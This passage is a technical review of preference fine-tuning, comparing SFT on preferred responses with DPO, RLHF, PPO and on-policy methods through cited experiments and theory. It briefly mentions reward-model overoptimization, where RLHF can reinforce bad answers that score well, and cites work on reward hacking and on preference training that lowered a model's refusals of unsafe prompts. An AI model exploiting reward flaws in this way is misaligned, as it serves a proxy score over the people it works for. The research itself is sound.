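A model can also have a bad tail because it has learned its training data correctly. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, checked 300 news headlines from Gigaword, a standard dataset for training models to write headlines. They found that 35% contained facts missing from the text the model would see. For instance, the headline for an article about new Microsoft software added the word "Thursday". A model that matched this dataset perfectly would invent details in about a third of its headlines, even though each particular detail would be rare.

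These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for headlines that the article fully supported. Kang and Hashimoto used this difference in a method they call loss truncation, which trains a model normally at first and then skips the examples with the highest loss. For Gigaword, they skipped 60% of the examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, human-judged quality rose from 0.58 to 0.70, while a measure of diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

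They also asked crowdworkers how much of the information in each headline came from the article:

| Headlines | Factual accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, random sampling | 2.96 |
| Ordinary training, beam search | 3.51 |
| Loss truncation, keeping only high-probability samples | 3.79 |
| Human-written | 3.63 |

Beam search, which looks for a high-probability sequence instead of sampling at random, achieved about two-thirds of the total improvement without changing training. Its outputs and the truncated model's filtered samples both lost most of the diversity.

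These experiments used an LSTM (an older kind of network) and data that no judge had filtered. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) shows that the method works less well when the bad examples don't have higher loss than the good ones. *Guarding Text Generation Models against Data Noise with Error Norm Truncation* (2023) points out that a token can be improbable because many different tokens would fit. A filter based on loss alone may therefore discard unusual good responses along with the bad ones.

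Preference data should have a thinner tail of poor responses, because judges have already rejected many of them. But judges make mistakes, and SFT on the winners keeps more of those mistakes than RLHF does. Suppose poor responses are rare and should always lose to good ones, but the judge errs a quarter of the time. By the earlier formula for winners, perfect SFT leaves each poor response with 2 × 0.25, or half, of its reference probability. A reward model trained on the same choices gives good responses a reward that is higher by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. Perfect RLHF would then cut the odds of a poor response to a third with $\beta = 1$, and by a factor of about 59,000 with $\beta = 0.1$. SFT keeps more of the tail here because its target distribution contains more of it, so reversing the direction of its KL wouldn't help.

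### Llama 2 and the worst answers

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, gives an influential account of this effect. Meta's researchers had expected to rely mainly on human-written demonstrations. They concluded that even skilled annotators' writing varies a lot, and that an SFT model learns this variation, including the worst writing. Annotators disagreed less when they compared two answers, so the reward model quickly learned to give the worst answers low scores. In plots of the scores for successive versions of the language model, the low-scoring answers gradually disappear.

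This supports the idea that RLHF removes a tail of bad responses, but the SFT model had learned that tail from its demonstrations. Meta used only rejection sampling, also called expert iteration, until the fourth RLHF version, so PPO was not the main cause of the removal. Repeated rounds of rejection sampling count as a reverse-KL method in Tajwar and colleagues' scheme. Meta sampled this way only from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on its selected answers, so they too learned from text that a reward model had filtered.

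RLHF doesn't target the worst cases specifically, because it maximizes average reward. A response with a probability of 0.1% and a reward 10 points below the average lowers that average by only 0.01. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) compares SFT, RLHF and a version of RLHF that gives more weight to bad outcomes, on tasks built from movie reviews and online comments. RLHF raised rewards more than SFT did, and the risk-averse version raised them most and did best on the most difficult prompts. (The tail in that study consists of difficult prompts, which is different from unlikely responses to one prompt.)

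### Rare good responses

If an excellent response is missing from the training data, the SFT loss has no term that directly raises its probability. Its probability can rise only if the model generalizes from similar responses. Otherwise, it tends to fall as the model assigns more probability to the responses in the data.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when the policy never produces the response, because the reward model scores only what the policy produces. In AlpacaFarm, PPO sampled about ten responses per instruction over the whole run, so a response with a probability of 0.1% had about a 1% chance of appearing. PPO is more likely to sample a rare quality that is useful for many prompts. If 0.1% of all responses had that quality, the run's 200,000 samples would include about 200 of them, and reinforcing these could make the quality more common across prompts.

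When Meta's researchers sampled more answers per prompt from the Llama 2 models, up to 100, the score of the best answer kept rising while the median stayed the same. After RLHF, the best temperature for finding high-scoring answers was 1.2 to 1.3, above the usual setting of 1, probably because the policy had become concentrated on fewer answers. A model can also lose good responses during training. RLHF V3, a version of the model trained only on samples from the version before it, got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data fixed this.

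*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of alternatives in math problems. The teacher was highly uncertain about the next token at 18.5% of positions in its solutions, compared with 6.8% for a student trained on its own text with reverse KL. When Jin and colleagues added a forward-KL term wherever the teacher was uncertain, a 4-billion-parameter student's average share of correct answers rose by 1.8 points, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose by 5.1 points. The added term covered only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, so the student could learn plausible alternatives without also having to learn very unlikely ones.

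RLHF may not benefit from finding a rare response, because the reward model can misjudge it. According to *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), the learned reward is least reliable for responses unlike those in the preference data. RLHF can therefore miss an excellent unusual answer or reinforce a bad one that scores well. The paper proposes adding the SFT loss to the RLHF objective, which keeps the policy closer to responses that the data cover.

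## What is lost without rejected responses and fresh samples?

SFT on the preferred responses doesn't use the rejected ones, or new responses sampled from the model as it changes. Experiments show that leaving out either can hurt performance, mainly when the reference model rarely produces the best responses. When the reference model already gives good responses often, SFT does about as well as methods that use this extra data.

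### The better of two bad answers

A "preferred" response has only beaten one other response. If both draft replies to the professor are rude, the labeler still has to choose one, and SFT trains on it as if it were a good reply. In the three-response example, the bad response C makes up 21% of the winners, and 16 of those 21 points come from pairs in which both responses were C. SFT raises the probability of C on these pairs, while a reward model learns nothing from them, and neither does DPO, because its upward and downward pushes on C's probability cancel.

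The rejected response also shows in which direction the model should change. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, describe a policy with three possible responses and only two adjustable weights, which we can apply to the length of a reply. One weight is the score of a long reply, the other is the score of a short reply, and a medium reply's score is the average of the two. All three start out equally likely. Suppose every pair in the data compares a long reply with a medium one, and people choose the medium one 73% of the time. Perfect training then gives:

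| Reply | Before training | SFT on winners | DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 33% | 48% | 9% |
| Medium | 33% | 32% | 24% |
| Short | 33% | 21% | 67% |

SFT makes long replies more common, even though people liked them less. The preferred replies are 73% medium, 27% long and never short. The policy has only two weights, so it fits them best by shifting toward long replies. From the same pairs, DPO learns that shorter is better and extends this to short replies, which nobody has judged. This is an improvement only if people prefer short replies to medium ones. Fresh samples would help here too, since the starting policy writes short replies a third of the time and a judge could compare them with the others.

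### How reinforcement learning uses bad responses

REINFORCE and PPO train on bad responses as well as good ones. In the version that Tajwar and colleagues use, the algorithm first normalizes the rewards in a batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation:

$$\bar r_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

It then changes the policy's weights to move each response's log-probability in proportion to $\bar r_i$. If four replies have rewards of 5, 4, 3 and 2, the normalized rewards are +1.16, +0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. The update lowers the log-probabilities of the last two replies, although their original rewards were positive. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes the same principle in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a standard method, which compares each response with the mean of a group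 of responses to the same prompt.

Such a downward push is a negative gradient, like the one DPO applies to rejected responses. When responses are sampled from the current policy, subtracting the mean reward makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction, because probabilities must sum to one and raising some responses lowers the others anyway. On a fixed dataset the subtraction doesn't average out this way, so adding a negative gradient can change the policy that training produces.

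The common methods differ in which of the two ingredients they use:

| | Only raises likelihoods | Also lowers the likelihood of worse responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses | SFT on preferred responses, one round of best-of-n | DPO, IPO |
| Fresh responses | Repeated best-of-n | REINFORCE, PPO, on-policy DPO |

IPO (identity preference optimization) is similar to DPO but uses a squared-error loss. On-policy DPO samples responses from the current model, ranks them with a reward model, and applies the DPO loss to the resulting pairs.

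### Why fresh samples can help

SFT on winners can at most double any response's probability, but repeating it with fresh samples removes that limit. If the judge never makes mistakes, one round raises the probability of response A in the three-response example from 5% to 9.75%, the same as best-of-2 sampling. If the new model generates the next set of pairs, a second round matches best-of-4 sampling from the original model, and $k$ rounds match best-of-$2^k$. A's probability rises to 19% after two rounds, 56% after four and 81% after five. Five rounds use ten responses per prompt, compared with 32 for best-of-32 sampling from the original model.

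Repeated selection has no natural stopping point, however, and the policy eventually gives only A. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in methods that use each round's policy as the reference model for the next. After $K$ perfect rounds, these methods reach the RLHF optimum with $\beta$ divided by $K$. Keeping the original reference model in the penalty avoids this.

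### Testing the two ingredients

Tajwar and colleagues tested fresh samples and negative gradients separately and together, starting with a bandit problem, a task in which each prompt calls for one decision with an immediate reward. A transformer with 0.9 million parameters takes one token as input and generates a ten-token response from a vocabulary of 100. The reward is averaged over the ten tokens, and the training methods have access to its exact value. The experiment uses two reward functions, one that peaks at token 70, which the reference model rarely generates, and one that peaks at token 20, close to the tokens it generates most often.

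According to the paper's formulas, the reference model generates token 20 about eight times as often as token 70. If each of the ten tokens follows this distribution, the model is about a billion times as likely to generate the ideal response for the second reward function as the ideal response for the first.

The researchers tested the effect of fresh samples by giving repeated best-of-n a fixed sampling budget and varying how often it drew new responses. Small, frequent batches from the latest policy worked better than large, infrequent ones for both reward functions. Stale samples did much less harm when the reward peaked at token 20.

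To test negative gradients, the researchers compared methods that train on a fixed set of responses from the reference model. IPO did better than both best-of-n and reward-weighted regression, a form of SFT that gives high-reward responses more weight. Best-of-n then matched IPO when the researchers added a term to its loss that lowers the probability of the responses that weren't selected, so the negative gradient was probably responsible for IPO's advantage. They applied the term only to responses above a certain probability, because otherwise the loss can fall without limit. IPO's advantage was again smaller when the reward peaked at token 20, and in a simpler version with one-token responses, best-of-n beat IPO on that reward function.

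The next experiments used language models, with reward models trained on preference pairs. The true reward was still a simple rule about length:

- **Min Length:** Shorter responses are better, and the reference model rarely writes very short ones.
- **Mode Length:** The best responses have the dataset's average length, 203, which is typical of the reference model.
- **Skew Length:** Shorter responses are better again, but the researchers cut 95% of the responses in the preference data short, so the data look unlike the reference model's own output.

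In Mode Length, SFT on the preferred responses did about as well as DPO, and PPO did about equally well with fresh and stale samples. In Min Length and Skew Length, DPO clearly beat SFT, and PPO improved faster with fresher samples.

Fresh samples can be used more than once. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Repeated best-of-n benefited from a second update but got worse with many more, probably because it lacks PPO's limit on how far old samples can move the policy.

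Tajwar and colleagues also report final results for the three problems in which the best responses are rare:

| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Bandit reward, peak at token 70 | Min Length: response length | Skew Length: response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO on fixed data | No | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| Repeated reward-weighted regression | Yes | No | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
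| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Combining fresh samples with a contrastive loss gave the best or joint-best result in every column. On-policy DPO, which combines the two, took 0.4 hours on each length task, while PPO took 4.8 and 7.3 hours. But in Min Length, DPO beat PPO using only fixed data. This may be because a model that learns from comparisons that shorter is better can extend this beyond the lengths in its data, as in the example with long, medium and short replies. Some of the differences are uncertain, because PPO's average length of 20.5 in Min Length has a reported spread of 25.4, and DPO's 11.8 in Skew Length has one of 14.0.

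In both of these length tasks, the ideal response is empty, so the results measure how quickly and how far each method can move a model toward a known goal, which is only part of what makes a good assistant.

### Experiments with realistic preferences

Tajwar and colleagues then tested ordinary instructions, using Pythia-1.4B to write two responses to each AlpacaFarm prompt and a "gold" reward model, trained on human preferences, to choose between them. REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression both achieved higher gold rewards with fresher samples. Among methods that use only fixed data, DPO improved on the reference model more than SFT on the preferred responses did.

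DPO also had a large advantage over SFT on UltraFeedback. The policy was Mistral-7B, already trained with SFT on GPT-3.5's responses, and the gold reward model had 13 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from stronger models, including GPT-4, so DPO's advantage isn't limited to pairs that the policy generated.

These experiments are evidence that fresh samples and a contrastive loss each help on realistic data, but they have some limits. Reward models, not people, judged the final outputs. The paper reports results for combining the two only on the bandit and length tasks, and it doesn't examine how the quality of the reward model affects the results.

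Judges' preference for long responses may matter here too. Tajwar and colleagues argue that it makes real preference data resemble Min Length more than Mode Length, because the reference model rarely writes responses as long as the highest-scoring ones.

Fresh samples helped most when the best responses were rare, even though a single reverse-KL update does little for rare responses. Over many updates, the policy can reach extremely short responses without producing any at the start. It can first reinforce responses that are slightly shorter than average, which makes even shorter ones likely enough to appear in the next batch. SFT can't do this because its dataset is fixed.

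### SFT can make rejected responses more likely

Tajwar and colleagues found that in the AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback runs, SFT on the preferred responses also raised the likelihood of the rejected ones, and the gap between the two hardly grew. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) reported the same result in *ORPO* when they fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Some rejected responses ended up more likely than the preferred ones.

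Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on preferred responses can make rejected responses more likely too. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the SFT loss, which has no penalty for rejected responses. The loss does push down the probability of every token other than the correct one at each position. But both responses answer the same prompt, often in similar words, and the model uses the same weights for both, so most of what makes the preferred response more likely also raises the probability of the rejected one.

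Training on preferred replies can also make rejected replies more likely, which can help at first. OPT-350M had no previous training as an assistant, so it first had to learn to write dialogue, and even a rejected reply is closer to dialogue than a random piece of web text. But the model should then learn to tell good replies from bad ones, and SFT does little to separate them.

### DPO can make preferred responses less likely

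DPO reliably widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses, but it can do so by making both less likely. Tajwar and colleagues found that this happened when they trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They think the results differed because the UltraFeedback responses come from models of different ability and are easier to tell apart, and because the larger policy has enough capacity to treat them differently. The amount of data also matters. In the bandit problem, IPO raised the likelihood of preferred responses when there were few prompts but lowered it when there were many.

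If both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely. In the example with three lengths, DPO lowers the probability of the medium reply from 33% to 24%, even though people preferred it, because the probability of the short reply rises so much. Song and colleagues use their version of this example to show that such a drop can be desirable when the best response is missing from the data.

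Preference training can also make a model less safe. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful responses. This happened mainly because some pairs had preferred and rejected responses with similar internal representations in the model. Removing those pairs largely prevented the drop in refusals.

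Another mechanism, the squeezing effect, involves rejected responses that are already unlikely. Suppose a policy gives the preferred response a probability of 10%, the rejected one 5%, and a third response 85%. If each has its own logit, one gradient step of size 1 aimed only at lowering the rejected response's log-probability changes these to about 5%, 1% and 94%. The step raises the other two logits in proportion to the responses' current probabilities. The third response's logit therefore rises much more than the preferred one's, and the preferred response loses almost half its probability.

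DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred response. If both pushes are equally strong in the example, that probability rises to 24% instead of falling. In a real language model, the probabilities of both responses depend on the same weights, so the upward push can be much less effective.

Rejected responses are useful, but a loss that lowers their probability too aggressively can undo part of the benefit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response can dominate training because the logarithm magnifies changes in small probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the squeezing effect in models that process both images and text, and traces it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces the squeezing effect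 to negative gradients.

### How much of the response space the data must cover

Song and colleagues explain mathematically why DPO and IPO can need more varied data than RLHF. Their analysis assumes that the reference model writes the responses in the preference data. They measure coverage by how much more likely a response can be under some other policy $\pi$ than under the reference model:

$$\max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

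Global coverage requires this to hold for every possible policy, with a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$, so in practice the reference model must give every response a reasonable probability. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, with a constant $C_{\text{local}}$ that is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and can be much smaller.

"The Importance of Online Data: Understanding Preference Fine-tuning via Coverage" proves that DPO can fail completely without global coverage, with an example that has three possible responses. The reference model produces only the first two, so the third never appears in the data. Suppose the first two are equally good and each has a reference probability of 50%, so the best policy also gives each 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$, a DPO policy whose implied reward is 0.01 too low for each of them gives them about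 45% each, and the remaining 10% or so goes to the third response.

This error doesn't affect the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the implied rewards of the first two responses, because both are off by the same amount. But the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, because the policy gives a response that the reference model never gives. The RLHF objective is therefore minus infinity, even though DPO learned the rewards almost perfectly on its data. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

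RLHF avoids this because it computes the penalty on the policy's own responses. If the policy starts to give the third response, that response appears among the samples and incurs a very large penalty. As long as the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$, so local coverage is enough. If the average squared error of the learned rewards is $\varepsilon$, each method's shortfall from the best possible value of the RLHF objective is at most proportional to

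$$\text{DPO:}\;\; C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{RLHF:}\;\; C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

A real language model gives almost every response a nonzero probability, so the failure in the example, where the divergence is infinite, is unlikely. But the probabilities can be extremely small, which makes $C_{\text{glo}}$ enormous and DPO's guarantee nearly useless. The local constant can also be very large, because a policy with a modest average KL divergence can still make a few responses far more likely than the reference model does.

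These theorems concern DPO and IPO and don't explain why SFT underperforms RLHF. SFT handles the counterexample better than DPO does. Moving 10% of the probability to the third response makes both responses in the data less likely, which raises the SFT loss by 0.1. SFT would correct this shift without fresh samples, though it would still learn nothing from the rejected responses.

### Fresh samples without new labels

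The coverage analysis suggests that fresh samples could help even if nobody scores them. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a reverse-KL penalty computed on new responses from the current policy. These responses need no human labels or reward model.

On the Reddit summarization task, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO raised the win rate for Pythia-1.4B from 42% to 46%, and the model's KL divergence from the reference model fell from 45 to 27. For Pythia-2.8B, the win rate rose from 44% to 51% and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds, and the win-rate gain for the smaller model was less than twice the variation between runs.

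The researchers also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. Fresh samples therefore help partly by preventing unwanted changes, apart from any better responses they uncover. HyPO still had a lower win rate than published PPO results on the summarization task, and the researchers suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

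### Fresh samples with new labels

The theoretical advantage of fresh responses is larger if someone labels them. Kim and colleagues compare DPO on pairs from the original model with on-policy DPO, in which each round's policy generates the next set of pairs. Let the constant $C$ measure how poorly the starting policy covers the target, and let $\epsilon$ be the error that remains in the policy's weights. In their simplified model of a policy, any method limited to the original model's pairs can need on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ labeled pairs. On-policy DPO needs about $C$ pairs per round and a number of rounds that grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, or about $1/\epsilon^2$ pairs if that is more.

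Both methods need roughly $C$ pairs before they can learn much, because they must first find some good responses. After that, each on-policy round moves the model closer to the target, so the next pairs it generates are more informative. Pairs from the original model remain as uninformative as they were at the start. In experiments, Kim and colleagues also found that on-policy DPO outperformed ordinary DPO and kept improving from round to round.

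Labeling fresh responses costs more than generating them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that fully online training needs frequent access to a human annotator or a reward model. It costs less to have the current model write one batch of responses before training starts and mix the resulting preference pairs with existing data.

Kim and colleagues also assume in their proof that every new label follows people's true preferences. RLHF doesn't satisfy this assumption, because its labels come from a reward model trained on the original comparisons. On-policy training would therefore converge to the reward model's preferences, including its mistakes.

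## Why would a reward model learned from the same data help?

A separate reward model can help even though everything it learns about people's preferences is already in the comparisons. The best-supported explanation is that judging a response is simpler than writing one. If so, a network can learn to judge from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning can use its judgments to train a model on the harder task of writing. But most of the evidence comes from one summarization task and small models, and later work disputes part of it.

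### The information puzzle

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, trace the puzzle to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that processing data can lose information about where the data came from but can't add any. Training a reward model is such a processing step, and the policy's new responses add no information either, because no person judges them. In principle, one could compute the optimal policy from the reward model without those responses, by working backward from the end of every possible response, but there are far too many to do this in practice.

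Two older arguments for reinforcement learning don't apply here. One is that practice lets a learner see its own mistakes and learn to recover from them, but a language model can't delete a token it has already written. The other is that representing a reward takes a smaller model than representing a policy, but in practice reward models are often at least as large as the policy.

### When the reward model makes no difference

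Under ideal conditions, learning a reward model first leads to the same policy as training directly on the preference data. The offline method that Swamy and colleagues analyze is DPO with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model, so the reward that a policy implies is $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. Unlike SFT on preferred responses, this method also uses the rejected ones.

Their Theorem 2.2 shows that this method and RLHF produce the same policies if both find exact optima, the reward models and policies can express the same set of reward functions, and RLHF uses an entropy bonus in place of the usual KL penalty. Both methods minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so the best reward model is $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the best offline policy. Reinforcement learning with the entropy bonus then finds the policy proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, which is $\hat\pi$ again.

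In the three-response example, the rewards behind the judge's choices are 3, 0 and −2. The offline method needs log-probabilities that differ by the same amounts, which gives A 94.7%, B 4.7% and C 0.6%. RLHF first learns each response's reward $r$, then makes the response's probability proportional to $e^r$, which gives the same percentages.

Theorem 2.3 adds the reference model back and shows that RLHF equals DPO. It also assumes that the policy class includes the best policies for the DPO loss, both with and without the reference model. Both methods now give A 62%, while perfect SFT on the winners gives it 9%, so the "likelihood" in the paper's title is not the one that SFT maximizes.

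Xiao and colleagues' similar derivation has a flaw that doesn't arise here, because the forward KL compares the predicted choices between two responses with the actual choices and doesn't require a substitute target.

Both theorems are about the full set of optimal policies. If the data leave some responses unjudged, many policies can fit equally well, and two training runs may still end at different ones.

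### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the two routes give equal results, using Pythia models on the Reddit summarization task. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same SFT checkpoint and trained on the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons. The reward model had just one extra layer.

For online DPO, a form of on-policy DPO, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones that the reward model ranked best and worst formed a new preference pair. The loss, optimizer and settings were the same as for ordinary DPO. The policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before training, so the procedure is much simpler than PPO. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with human-written ones on 600 test posts, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports averages over three runs:

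| Training | Win rate, 1.4B (%) | Win rate, 2.8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on human-written summaries | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With the same starting model and number of training steps, training on pairs labeled by the reward model gave results about 6 points better than training on the human comparisons the reward model had learned from. The loss was also the same, so the difference must come from the summaries or their labels. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that repeated rounds of DPO, with labels from a preference model fitted to the original pairs, consistently beat ordinary DPO.

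Starting online DPO from the DPO model raised the smaller model's win rate by almost 10 points, while a second pass of ordinary DPO added only 2.5. Part of the larger gain may come from a looser constraint, since the online run used the DPO model as its reference and so could move further from the SFT model than ordinary DPO could.

The experiment doesn't include SFT on preferred responses, because its SFT model learned from human-written summaries. It therefore bears on why RLHF might beat DPO, which uses the rejected responses. Unlike DPO, SFT on preferred responses also leaves out the rejected ones.

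### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues use the information argument, rather than an experiment, to reject the idea that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. The model that labels those samples learned from the old data, so its labels can't add new information about preferences. But fresh samples could still make the existing information easier to use.

Song and colleagues' coverage results suggest that DPO may fail to keep the policy near the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept this as a contributing factor but doubt that it is the whole cause, since adding a reverse-KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap and SimPO, which has no reference model, does well on several benchmarks. They also note that their online and offline runs used the same regularizer, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same regularizer can keep a policy closer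 to the reference model when the training pairs come from that policy.

Another possibility is that fresh samples make optimization easier. A Sudoku's clues already determine the solution, but filling in a few more squares makes the rest easier to find, and redundant training pairs might help similarly. To test this, the researchers added prompts from the SFT dataset to online DPO, which nearly tripled the number of training pairs. The win rate barely rose, from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. But the original number of pairs might already have been enough to get the benefit.

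A reward model might also make better use of varied data than a policy can. The human comparisons involve summaries from many models. In a narrower dataset made to test this explanation, the 1.4B SFT model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the winner. DPO on this dataset won 56.8% of the time, and online DPO on top of it won 65.2%. This 8.4-point gap is only slightly smaller than the one with the human comparisons.

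However, online DPO starting from the SFT model won just 58.8%, which is 2 points better than DPO instead of 6. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since both methods now train on the SFT model's own summaries and differ mainly in who labels them. But it also suggests that much of the 6-point advantage in the main experiment came from training on the model's own summaries. (The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4o both labeled the pairs and judged the results.)

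The last candidate is that separate reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses than the rewards implied by a policy. The experiments support this one. The researchers measured how well each kind of reward predicted human choices that it hadn't seen in training, where guessing scores 0.5:

| Source of the reward | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO policy | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Policy trained on comparisons without a reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
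| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The ranking was the same when each reward was used to pick the best of up to 25 new summaries. It remains unexplained why three versions of the same network, trained on the same comparisons, differ at all, even on familiar kinds of text.

### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues start their own explanation with the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognizing one. For example, solving a Sudoku can take an hour, but checking a completed one takes seconds. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that computers can check solutions to many problems quickly but can't find them quickly.

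For language models, the difference comes from writing one token at a time. A reward model only scores finished responses. To choose the next token well, a policy needs to know how good the possible endings are after each choice. With $\beta = 1$ and an entropy bonus, the optimal policy picks the next token with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where

$$Q(x, y_{\le t}) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } y_{\le t}} e^{r(x,\,y)}$$

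Even a simple rule for judging can require a complicated policy. For example, a judge of a rhyming couplet only has to check whether the two lines rhyme, but the writer has to end the first line on a word that leaves a sensible rhyme available for the second. Converting a policy into its implied reward only takes a logarithm, while converting a reward into its optimal policy means computing sums like the one above, which is what reinforcement learning is for.

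The hypothesis also depends on neural networks learning simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the networks are much larger than necessary. Simplicity alone would not be enough, because the reward model and the policy in these experiments are almost the same network and could represent equally complicated functions. Considerable evidence shows that networks learn this way, but researchers don't agree on why.

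If both assumptions hold, RLHF first finds a fairly simple reward function that fits the comparisons and then returns a policy that is optimal for it. DPO has to search through all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but aren't optimal for any simple reward. Theorem 3.1 in the paper shows that offline training would match RLHF if it were restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, provided the available policies include all of those. Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to impose this restriction without first training a reward model.

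A reward model learned from the same data could help because it adds the assumption that people judge by something fairly simple. If that assumption is correct, the learner needs less data.

The reward model's advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons. But when the researchers trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the data, the gap stayed roughly constant. They argue that this is consistent with their hypothesis because the reward model may become more complicated as the data grow while remaining simpler than its optimal policy. This explanation makes the prediction hard to test.

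### Testing the hypothesis

The first piece of evidence is that small reward models work about as well as large ones. Swamy and colleagues used reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. The size of the reward model made almost no difference with either a 1.4B or a 6.9B policy, but the larger policy did much better than the smaller one. They conclude that judging summaries takes a simpler function than writing them. Another reading is that all three reward models had learned all they could from 93,000 noisy comparisons.

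The hypothesis also predicts that online training should stop helping if judging becomes as hard as writing. The researchers tested this prediction in two ways, both with the 1.4B model.

The first experiment made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. With a single token, the sum in the formula for $Q$ has only one term, so the policy and the reward are equally complicated. Two-word summaries come close to that. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. DPO won 21.9% of the time and online DPO won 23.2%, so online DPO's gain over DPO fell from almost 10 percentage points to about 1.

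They then made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary's wording matches a human-written one. Neither model could see the human-written summary. A perfect judge would need to know its text, and a model that knew the text could get a perfect score by copying it. Online DPO again failed to help, scoring 0.352 compared with 0.354 for DPO and 0.358 for a second pass of DPO.

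Both results match the prediction, but other explanations would predict them too. A two-word summary leaves a policy little room to drift from its training data, so fresh samples should help less, regardless of why they help. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict similarity to a text that wasn't in its input. Its predictions may have been too inaccurate to help, whichever hypothesis is correct.

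The gap between DPO and online DPO might also differ with larger models or with PPO. Most of the results depend on GPT-4o's judgments of summaries, and nobody directly measured the complexity of a reward function or a policy. Swamy and colleagues describe their hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it.

### Do implied rewards suffer from having to write?

A DPO policy has to serve as both judge and writer, and Swamy and colleagues suggest that this is why its implied reward predicts human choices less well. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute this. They prove that an implied reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if the policy's chance of writing a correct answer satisfies

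$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \;\le\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that chance needs to grow by a factor of at most about 22,000. If it starts at one in a trillion, the policy can become a perfect judge and still write a correct answer less than once in 45 million attempts.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A Pythia-1B policy trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes told them apart 99.3% of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it never wrote a valid route itself.

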